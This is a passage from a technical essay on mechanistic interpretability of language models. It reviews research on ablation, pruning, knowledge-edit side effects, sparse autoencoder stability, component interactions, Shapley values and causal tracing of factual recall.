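- In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function $f$ sits between the two matrices, and $f(R\,W_1x)$ is generally not $R\,f(W_1x)$. One can still reorder the neurons. In the gated layers of Llama-style models one can also multiply a neuron's "up" weights by some number and divide its "down" weights by the same number, if the gate stays fixed, as Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out.
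- Many models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. According to Kim, this rules out most changes of code between queries and keys but leaves rescaling possible. It doesn't affect values and outputs.
- The residual stream passes through a normalization step that subtracts the mean of its entries and fixes their overall size. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), the remaining freedom consists of rotations that leave the vector of all ones in place. Every layer has to use the same rotation, whereas each head can have a code of its own.

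Ablating some parts of a network is therefore more meaningful than ablating others. Deleting a whole head does the same damage whatever its internal code. The permitted changes can reorder MLP neurons but otherwise leave them intact. They can, however, change what a single coordinate inside a head represents. In the example above, deleting the first coordinate of the original code removes the fact about the tower but not the one about the Colosseum, and after the swap it does the reverse. If $R$ is instead a rotation by 45 degrees, the same deletion makes the network return an equal mixture of "Paris" and "Rome" for both landmarks.

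Kim proves a general version of this for products of two low-rank matrices. Depending on the code, deleting one internal coordinate can change the product by any amount above a fixed minimum. To show how this can affect practical decisions, he rescaled the queries and keys of a sentiment classifier's heads without changing any prediction. He then ranked the heads in the original and rescaled versions by the size of their gradients and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. Four of the 22 differed between the versions. One pruned model classified 94.84 percent of the validation examples correctly and the other 50.92 percent. When he ranked the heads by how removing them affected the output, the results for the two versions matched in every test.

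### Skills that pruning did not separate

These examples show how entanglement could affect an experiment, but not how common it is in trained networks. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this question in *On the creation of narrow AI* because they wanted to extract small specialized models from large general ones, which would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

The first experiments used parity tasks. The input had six control bits and 18 task bits, and each control bit had its own subtask with three task bits of its own. The network had to give the parity of all the task bits whose control bits were on. The training data contained subtasks 0, 1 and 2, both separately and combined, and likewise subtasks 3, 4 and 5. The two families depend on different task bits, so a network could in principle have used separate neurons for them.

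They then tried to keep the combination of 0, 1 and 2 while removing the combination of 3, 4 and 5. For each neuron, they measured how much ablating it changed the average loss on the skill they wanted to keep. They deleted neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least, and then trained the pruned network on that skill for 1,000 more steps, which was too few to learn it from scratch. In a related experiment, none of 40 networks learned a combined task from two billion examples of that task alone, while 27 of 40 did when the data also contained the simple subtasks. If the skill came back, the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism.

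Accuracy fell quickly without the extra training. With it, they could remove many more neurons, but even after deleting as many as the wanted skill could tolerate, they could often still recover some of the unwanted skill. The neurons needed for the wanted skill had also been carrying part of the unwanted one. The skills were much more entangled from some random starting points than from others, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill cleanly. The task was the same each time, so it can't have forced the skills to become entangled.

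They could also make the skills easier to separate. They trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty on the weights known as the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty adds up the lengths of these groups, so it favours setting whole neurons to zero over shrinking all weights a little. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. But the extra training included no examples of the unwanted skill, so nothing stopped the penalty from destroying it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a skill separable, but no evidence that the skill was separable before this training.

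Michaud and colleagues also pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. Ablating every neuron in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its weights by their gradients. The rescalings that distorted the gradient rankings cancel out in these products. Pruning the MLP neurons with the lowest scores raised the loss quickly, and further training on Python brought it down again. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that they could find with these scores.

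I put less weight on this than on the parity result, because retraining may have repaired what the pruning broke, hiding a real difference between the neurons. They also didn't test the pruned language models on anything except Python, and they concede that a better pruning method might separate skills that theirs could not. Writing Python is also a much broader ability than knowing where a tower is.

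### Entanglement between facts, and the side effects of edits

Single facts are the subject of Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*. They wanted to predict which other facts a model would get wrong after someone edited one of its facts by changing its weights. Their score, called CLARE, compares two facts before any edit. For each fact, one runs the model on a prompt and records the residual stream at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the layers, at the end of the range that causal tracing associates with factual recall. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

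$$\text{CLARE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The two-fact matrix $M$ suggests why this might work. We could change the Eiffel Tower's answer by adding $d\,(1, 0)$ to $M$, which adds $d$ to the output for the tower's key. The Colosseum's key overlaps the tower's by 0.6, so its output changes by $0.6\,d$. Editing one fact should therefore disturb another more when their keys are more similar.

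Baser and colleagues tested the score on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using five editing methods and, for each model, 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact. They measured how far the edit moved the logits for the control fact and how much it changed the log-probability of the original answer. The rank correlation between the score and these side effects was between 0.70 and 0.92. An older method, which compares the gradients of the two facts, had correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. Side effects were small for pairs with a score below about 0.7 and rose steeply above it.

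They also computed scores for 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, Audrey Hepburn's place of birth had a score above 0.7 with 1,222 other facts. One cluster of closely connected facts contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. An experimenter who checks only other facts about Audrey Hepburn would miss most of the facts at risk.

The correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random pairs would. Their results by layer also give lower correlations for what appears to be the same comparison, 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. A high score also doesn't guarantee that editing one fact will damage the other. Changing Denmark's capital to London in GPT2-XL barely affected the model's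 answer for Sweden, although the two facts had a score of 0.88.

They describe the analysis as correlational, and it doesn't establish that the two facts share weights. Two prompts about capitals may produce similar vectors because both are about capitals, while later layers keep the countries apart. The score is still useful for choosing demanding controls. If an ablation removes one fact but leaves the highest-scoring facts intact, that is much better evidence of a specific effect than if it leaves low-scoring facts intact, since those would probably have survived anyway.

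### Whether the fact is compact in another basis

Someone who believes that facts are localized can reply that this problem comes from looking for them in individual neurons. In the triangle, features 2 and 3 are each spread over two neurons, but each is still a single direction, like feature 1. An experimenter who removed directions instead of neurons would find each feature in one place.

One way to look for such directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the features found so far respond to one kind of thing much more consistently than single neurons do, and that some of them causally influence the model's behaviour. Another method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a rotation of the activations and then swaps a few of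 the rotated coordinates between runs. This has revealed variables that fit into a small subspace even though they are spread over many neurons.

The reply is correct that a fact spread over neurons may still be compact in some other description. But compactness is easy to achieve if the description is chosen afterwards, because any activation vector becomes a single coordinate when the first axis is drawn through it. The claim is informative only if the same set of directions works for many facts, and on prompts that were not used to find those directions.

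It also matters whether there is one such set or many. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary sparse autoencoders are highly unstable, so that two training runs on the same data are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes (the lists of which directions are active, and how strongly). They also prove that for some dictionaries, even when the dictionary is fixed, a second encoder can reconstruct the activations just as accurately as the first while using different directions for some of the inputs.

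The triangle shows how this can happen. The directions of features 1 and 2 sum to $\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$, which is the opposite of feature 3's direction. If the code allows negative amounts, the same activation can mean either that features 1 and 2 are present or that feature 3 is present with a minus sign, and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

Nelson and colleagues show that the codes become nearly unique if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the activations densely, directions that are active together are distinct enough, and the combinations in which they occur are varied enough. Their modified autoencoders were more stable than standard ones and reconstructed the activations better. Retraining the autoencoder and comparing the results can partly test whether a given dictionary meets these conditions.

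*PhysSAE* (2026) made this comparison in networks that solve physics equations. It trained three autoencoders on each network and matched their directions as closely as possible. The average cosine between matched directions was only about 0.35, where 1 means identical, but its measure of causal localization was stable across networks trained from different starting points. So it may be possible to measure reliably how concentrated a computation is without being able to identify which directions it uses. However, these were not language models, and the directions were compared across retrained autoencoders, whereas localization was compared across retrained networks.

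If two dictionaries divide up the same activations differently, removing "the Eiffel Tower feature" means subtracting a different vector in each. One dictionary might have a single direction for the tower, while the other has one for Paris and one for monuments. Ablation could then affect little besides what the model recalls about the tower with the first dictionary, but impair recall about every monument with the second, even though the model is the same. Even a dictionary that came out the same every time would locate the fact only in the activations, not in the weights.

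## Measuring parts that work only in combination

To find out how several components combine to produce a fact, one has to test the model with different combinations of them missing.

### A score for every combination

Let $v(S)$ be the model's recall score after the experimenter ablates every component under study except those in the set $S$. The score might be the logit of "Paris", its probability, or 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With two components, A and B, the experimenter measures four scores: $v(AB)$ for the intact model, $v(A)$ without B, $v(B)$ without A, and $v(\text{none})$ without either.

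An experiment that removes only A compares two of these scores. Their difference, $v(AB) - v(B)$, is the *single-ablation effect* of A. The *interaction* uses all four:

$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

This is the effect of removing A while B is intact, minus the effect of removing A when B is already gone. It also equals the sum of the two single-ablation effects minus the effect of removing both components. With a positive interaction, the joint ablation therefore does less harm than the single ablations add up to, and with a negative one it does more. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

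| | $v(AB)$ | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(\text{none})$ | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Interaction | Shapley values of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Independent parts | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The last column shows the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and is a standard way to divide a joint result among the parts that produced it. Imagine starting with every component ablated and restoring them one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of a component is the average rise in the score at the moment when it comes back:

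$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come back before component $i$. With two components there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl(v(A) - v(\text{none})\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(AB) - v(B)\bigr).$$

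If the model needs both A and B to recall a fact, restoring A raises the score by 0 when A is restored first and by 1 when it is restored second. If either part is enough, restoring A raises the score by 1 when it is first and by 0 when it is second. A's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them, even though removing only A destroys the recall in the first case and changes nothing in the second.

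Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the total, $v(AB) - v(\text{none})$, whereas the single-ablation effects add up to twice that if the model needs both components and to 0 if either is enough. With two components, Shapley values split the interaction $I$ equally, so $\phi_A$ is the single-ablation effect of A minus $I/2$. This makes it better to report the interaction separately.

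### Removing a component and restoring it

The interaction also explains why two common experiments can disagree. Removing A from the intact model gives $v(AB) - v(B)$, while restoring A in a model where everything else is disturbed gives $v(A) - v(\text{none})$. The difference between the two results is $I$.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this to activation patching. A is a single attention head, and B is everything that carries information around it. The paper ranks all the heads of a model by each experiment and compares the rankings.

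The agreement depended heavily on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.51 for a task in which the model had to complete a year so that it was later than one in the prompt, and 0.10 for the same task in GPT-2 XL. On a name-completion task ("Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to"), the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

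They also prove a bound that helps to explain these differences:

$$|I| \le \|\delta_A\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_A$ is how far changing the prompt moves the output of A, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the output of the rest, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of the score $\Psi$ as a function of the residual stream. Prompts that differ in a single word keep the first two factors small. So getting the same result from removing and restoring a component on such prompts doesn't show that the component works independently of the others. The interaction may reappear when an ablation moves the activations further.

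### An interaction that comes from the metric

Suppose two components each add 3 to the logit of "Paris", and the only rival answer, "Rome", has a logit of 5. Neither component affects the other or the logit of "Rome". The table shows the interaction for four ways of scoring the answer.

| Score | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of "Paris" | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
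| Probability of "Paris" | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.31 | −2.13 | −5.01 | −1.07 |
| 1 if "Paris" is the top answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two components' logit contributions add, but the experimenter could report a positive interaction, a negative one or none, depending on the metric. If the metric is whether "Paris" ranks first, the components appear to work only in combination.

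The interaction in probability also depends on the logit of the competing answer. If the logit of "Rome" were 1 instead of 5, the probability of "Paris" would be 0.99 with both components, 0.88 with only one and 0.27 with neither, giving an interaction of −0.50. The same components would then look partly redundant, although only the logit of "Rome" has changed.

Logits are therefore better for measuring how components combine. The probability or the top answer better shows whether the model would still say "Paris", but an interaction in those scores may come entirely from the softmax or from the threshold between right and wrong answers.

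### Facts that several mechanisms add up to

Models often seem to recall facts by adding up several partial answers. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), the main study of this, illustrates the idea with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "yes" has to beat a threshold of 1.5. Each part gives useful evidence, but the network answers "yes" only when both contribute.

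To find such parts in a language model, they used direct logit attribution, which takes each component's term in the sum for the final logit as its contribution. If a component writes the vector $c$ at the last token, its contribution to token $t$ is

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; c\cdot(w_t - \bar w),$$

where $w_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix, $\bar w$ the average column and $\sigma$ the rescaling factor from the actual run. McGrath and colleagues centre their logits in the same way. An ordinary run of the model is enough to compute this for every component, with no ablation.

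Chughtai and colleagues extended the method to show where a head's contribution comes from, by giving each position $s$ that the head attends to its own share:

$$\text{DLA}_t(h) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{s}\alpha_s\,(\tilde x_s W_V W_O)\cdot(w_t - \bar w)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the head's attention to position $s$, $\tilde x_s$ is the normalized residual stream there, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", this separates the part of the head's output that comes from the subject, "The Colosseum", from the part that comes from the relation, "is in the country of".

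They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Four mechanisms contributed to the answer at the last token:

- *Subject heads* take attributes of the subject from its tokens, often regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still adds a good deal to "basketball".
- *Relation heads* read the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as countries. They do not favour the correct one.
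- *Mixed heads* take information from both places.
- *MLP layers* at the last token also promote many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

They classified a head as a subject head if its contribution from the subject was on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and as a relation head in the reverse case. They concede that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

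The sum of a head's contributions can favour the right answer even when one of them favours a wrong one. This happened in head 15 of layer 22, a mixed head, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The contribution from the relation slightly favoured "games" (1.08) over "basketball" (1.03). The contribution from the subject added 0.40 to "basketball" but only about 0.27 to "games", so the total was highest for "basketball".

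The model's lower-ranked answers fit this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, it ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "France" gets support both for being a country and for its connection to the tower, while "Belgium" gets only the first kind of support and "Paris" only the second.

Leaving out several components that suppressed the answer, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct logit across the dataset, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. They left its indirect effects alone, because later components can compensate for a plain ablation. The loss, which is higher when the correct answer is less probable, rose in every case. These are four of the eight relations they report:

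| Relation | Loss when intact | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

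For countries, removing the relation heads had the largest effect. Assuming the loss is the usual cross-entropy, it lowered the typical probability of the correct country from about 0.60 to 0.02. Yet these heads hardly depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from a prompt about another subject, performance changed little on average. The heads only make countries more likely in general, so an experimenter who removed them and saw "France" disappear would be wrong to conclude that they stored the tower's country.

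Small ablation effects can also mislead. Removing the subject heads raised the loss for sports by only 17 percent, although some of them clearly extract an athlete's sport. Mixed heads, which were left in place, extract it too. The effect of ablating a single component is therefore a poor guide to whether it supplies the subject-specific part of the answer.

Some of the additivity follows from the residual stream, which sums direct contributions on any task. The empirical finding is that several different mechanisms each push the output towards the correct answer and that most would fail alone. This finding concerns only the last step. The subject heads read a vector that earlier MLP layers have enriched, and the model can easily need both an MLP layer and a head that reads from it.

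The heads' roles were also less distinct in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, where relation heads often promoted the correct sport while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked all attention from the relation to the subject, one such head promoted the same set of sports for every player, so earlier heads had probably copied information about the player to the relation's tokens.

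A component can make a large contribution without having a large causal effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) starts from direct logit attribution and passes the credit backwards to earlier components. On the name-completion task, components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even on control prompts without the task. The credit of components known to matter for the task mostly collapsed on the controls. Comparing a prompt with a matched control therefore takes little compute and can reveal contributions that act like a constant.

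### Predicting the effect of joint ablations

One can test additivity more directly by asking how well it predicts the removal of many components at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a method for this called COAR. For a single input, they ablate a random subset of the components, record the score, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. They then use linear regression to fit

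$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i\in S} w_i,$$

so that each component has one weight $w_i$, whatever else is missing. If components never interacted, this formula could predict every joint ablation exactly.

The main tests used image classifiers, and the score was the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. In a network with 2,306 components, Shah and colleagues fitted the weights on 50,000 random ablations of 10 percent of the components. For new subsets, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.74 on average when they removed 10 percent of the components and 0.68 when they removed 15 percent. In a larger network with 22,720 components, the correlation was 0.65 for ablations of 5 percent. Adding up single-ablation effects, the best of the four alternatives they tried, gave only 0.34. They also report that COAR predicts joint ablations in the language models GPT-2 and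 Phi-2.

A correlation of 0.74 means that the linear formula accounts for about 55 percent of the variance, and 0.34 means about 12 percent. Some of the remaining variance comes from error in estimating the regression's thousands of weights, not from interaction. The comparison suggests caution in extrapolating from single ablations. Removing 5 percent of the larger network takes out more than 1,100 components, and a component's effect in the intact model may be a poor predictor of its effect in a model so badly damaged.

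A good linear fit does not show that components work independently. In the two-component cases, suppose each component is missing from a random 10 percent of the trials. If the model needs both, the best linear formula has a correlation of 0.97 with the true score, even though each component is useless without the other. The formula makes its largest error when both are missing, which happens in only 1 percent of trials. If the components are redundant, so that either is enough, the correlation is only 0.43.

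In the same example, the fitted weight of each component is 0.9 if the model needs both and 0.1 if either is enough, so the weights distinguish two cases that have the same Shapley values. At an ablation rate of 50 percent, all the weights would be 0.5. The share of the model removed at a time therefore affects what such a regression measures.

The weights are still useful in practice. Shah and colleagues combined them to find eight components in the larger network whose removal cut its accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent, with little loss of overall accuracy.

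### When removing more does less harm

In a study of joint ablation in language models, *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the outputs of the MLP layers, the attention layers or both in windows of seven consecutive layers. They used trivia questions that the model had answered correctly and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell.

| Outputs set to zero | Fall in log-probability |
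| --- | --- |
| MLP layers | 9.59 |
| Attention layers | 3.86 |
| Both | 8.44 |

The single effects add up to 13.4, so the interaction is about 5. Removing both did even less harm than removing only the MLP layers. Ryu and colleagues infer that the effects are "not simply additive" and take the results to support concentrating on the MLP layers.

The choice of metric probably doesn't explain this. In the earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome", additive contributions made the joint fall in log-probability larger than the sum of the single falls, whereas here it is smaller. The MLP layers and the heads may carry out successive steps, so that removing one leaves little for the other to contribute. Alternatively, the model's predictions may already have been close to uniform. If all tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 were equally likely, the log-probability of the answer would be −11.8, and a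 fall of 9.6 goes most of the way there. The three numbers are compatible with both explanations. They also don't show that attention is unimportant, because removing it alone made the answer about 47 times less likely.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the name-completion task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier work had identified 26 of them as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.7. With the circuit ablated, the other 118 heads must therefore have reduced the logit difference on balance.

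Removing more components from a model can raise its recall score for a fact after earlier removals have lowered it. This undermines the natural method of searching for a fact by removing components until the model no longer recalls it, because the set of components removed when recall first fails depends on the order of removal.

### The cost of testing every combination

With more than two components, measuring the interactions between pairs may not be enough. For example, if any one of three neurons is sufficient to supply "Paris", removing one or two of them has no effect. Only removing all three does, so the effect is entirely a three-way interaction.

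In general, the effect of removing a set $M$ is a sum with one term for every non-empty subset of $M$:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus M) = \sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq M} J_T$$

For a single component, $J_T$ is the single-ablation effect. For a pair, it is the harm that ablating both does beyond the two single effects, with all other components intact, which is $-I$ in the earlier notation. For a trio, it is the part of the joint effect that the single components and pairs don't explain, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that activation patching follows the same kind of formula, so even a complete list of single-component results may not predict what a group of components does.

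There are too many terms to measure them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios, which are few enough to test, but about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets in total. For neurons, testing even the pairs takes a long time. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs. At a thousand runs per second, testing each pair on one prompt would take a year and a half.

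Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid the enumeration by fixing one set of components in advance. They measure the effect of removing each other component, once with the fixed set intact and once with that set removed. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of the terms of every order that link the component to the fixed set. With a fixed set of three heads, this takes 284 runs per prompt for the remaining 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They used this method to look for heads that take over when the main ones fail. In the name-completion circuit, removing the main heads together with these backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

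The shortcut gives only the total for each component, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. It also requires a good guess about which components to fix, which an experimenter can't make without some idea of where the fact might be. They could sample subsets at random, as COAR does, but a random sample will rarely remove every member of a small redundant group.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) looked for a rule that would predict the sign of the interaction between components ablated together in different layers, without measuring it, and found none. It also compared setting components to zero with patching in activations from another prompt at the same places. In all five cases it studied, the sizes of the two effects differed by 0.22 to 0.85, so a result from one kind of intervention may not carry over to the other.

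## Causal tracing: restoring one part of a corrupted run

The best-known evidence that language models store facts in their middle MLP layers comes from causal tracing, which restores parts of a model's computation instead of removing them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In the notation of the previous section, it measures $v(A) - v(\text{none})$, the gain from restoring A when everything else is disturbed, whereas ordinary ablation measures $v(AB) - v(B)$.

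### The three runs

Meng and colleagues describe a fact by its subject, relation and object. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is "Seattle". The method needs three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model reads the prompt, and the experimenter saves the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer) at every token and layer.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The other tokens and all the weights stay as they were. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so it usually gets the answer wrong.
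3. In the *corrupted run with restoration*, the noise is the same, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the clean one. The later layers then run without further interference.

If $o$ is the correct object, the total effect and the indirect effect are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

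These are the same terms as before, but here the cause is the noise on the subject, not the removal of a component. The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of this damage the restored state undoes.

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 facts. Meng and colleagues let the model continue a prompt and kept the text if it named the right object before any other capitalized word. On these prompts, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, averaged over ten draws of noise per prompt. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. (How much noise one adds, and of what kind, affects the size of the effects.)

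### Two places where the answer comes back

Restoring the last hidden state at the last token fully recovers the answer, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state. This recovery is therefore not evidence that the state stores the fact. Meng and colleagues were more interested in an earlier place where restoration also worked, at the last token of the subject.

| What they restored | Where the average effect peaked | Indirect effect (points) |
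| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last prompt token, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 |

(The last value is the difference between the restored probability, 16.5 percent, and the corrupted one. Layers count from 0.)

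Restoring a single hidden state in the first third of the network therefore undid almost half of the damage. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs helped about four times as much as restoring the attention outputs, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

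Some facts don't follow the average pattern. The decisive states were at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and at "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In the second case, the model may simply have guessed a French place from a French title. The selection rule only required a correct answer, so some of the 1,000 "facts" could be guesses of this kind, and tracing those prompts would locate the states behind the guess rather than a stored fact.

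### Severing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues tested whether the model needs the MLP layers to use a restored hidden state, which restoration alone does not show. They restored a hidden state at a subject token and kept the MLP outputs there fixed at their values from the corrupted run. The restored information could then reach the answer only by routes that bypassed the MLP layers at that position.

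States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Meng and colleagues put the change at about layer 18. A low-layer state at "Needle" must therefore contain something that later MLP layers have to process before the rest of the network can use it, and this processing is largely complete by the higher layers. This result is better evidence for the role of the MLP layers than the peaks in the table, because it shows that the restored state's effect depends on those layers.

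Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no comparable gap. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because freezing removes more clean information from the MLP layers than from the attention heads. An MLP layer reads only its own position, where the restoration has just supplied a clean vector, so freezing its output discards a nearly clean result. An attention head at "Needle" also reads "Space", which is still noisy, so much of what the head would have added was corrupted anyway. The test can therefore miss a head that combines the words of a name.

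### What the return of the answer shows

If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", the state was enough for the intact later weights to produce the answer. The state may already have contained the city, or only what the later weights needed to retrieve it.

In a simplified network for locating the Eiffel Tower, an early head combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a code for the tower, an MLP layer turns this code into "Paris", and a late head moves "Paris" to the end of the prompt.

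| Restored state | Its content | Does "Paris" return? | Does it return with the MLP layer frozen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream at "Tower" before the MLP layer | The tower's identity | yes | no |
| Stream at "Tower" after the MLP layer | The city | yes | yes |
| Output of the late head | The city | yes | yes |

All three states have the same indirect effect, although only the MLP layer's weights connect the tower with Paris. Freezing the MLP layer separates the first state from the other two.

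Now suppose the MLP layer only recognizes the name and converts it into a standard code for this landmark, which the late head's weights translate into "Paris". The second state then contains that code instead of the city, but every "yes" and "no" in the table stays the same. The link between the tower and Paris is now in the attention head, and neither restoring states nor severing the MLP layers would reveal the difference.

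Restoring an MLP *output* has the same problem in the other direction. In the clean run, the MLP layer computed its output from a vector that all the earlier layers had contributed to. If an earlier layer had already added the city to that vector, the restored output might only amplify it. The experiment shows that the output helps to recover the answer, but not that the weights that produced it contain the fact by themselves.

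### Why ten layers cannot point to one

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs in groups of ten layers because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. A result plotted at layer $\ell$ comes from restoring layers $\ell-4$ to $\ell+5$. The MLP peak at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network's layers.

Suppose layer 20 alone supplied a fact. Every window centred on a layer from 15 to 24 would include it, so the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide. If layers 15 to 24 each supplied a tenth of the fact, and their contributions added up, the plot would instead rise to a peak at layer 19 and then fall.

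These shapes are easy to tell apart for one fact, but not in an average over many. If each fact occupied a single layer, and these layers were evenly distributed between 15 and 24, the plateaus would average out to exactly the same peak as if each fact were spread over all ten layers.

The weak effect of single layers is evidence against the idea that one layer usually supplies the whole answer, but it does not show how the ten layers work together. If their effects were equal and added up, each would contribute about 0.66 points, which could reasonably be called negligible. The layers could also depend on each other. If the experimenter restores only layer 17, layer 18 still receives a mostly corrupted stream and adds a mostly corrupted output, and so do the layers after it. Restoring ten layers replaces all these outputs at once. Because the indirect effect is a difference in probability,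 the softmax can also give a joint restoration a larger effect than the sum of the separate ones.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers accumulate information, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. They did not claim that each fact has its own layer. To test the conjecture, they wrote new facts into the weights of a single layer, which provides a different kind of evidence from tracing.

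### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Causal tracing tests which states are enough to restore the answer. In 2023, Geva and colleagues instead looked for routes that the model needed. They blocked attention between particular token positions in the layers under study by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which reduces the corresponding weight to zero.

They did this for nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at one layer could otherwise pass through at the next. They used only prompts that the model had completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

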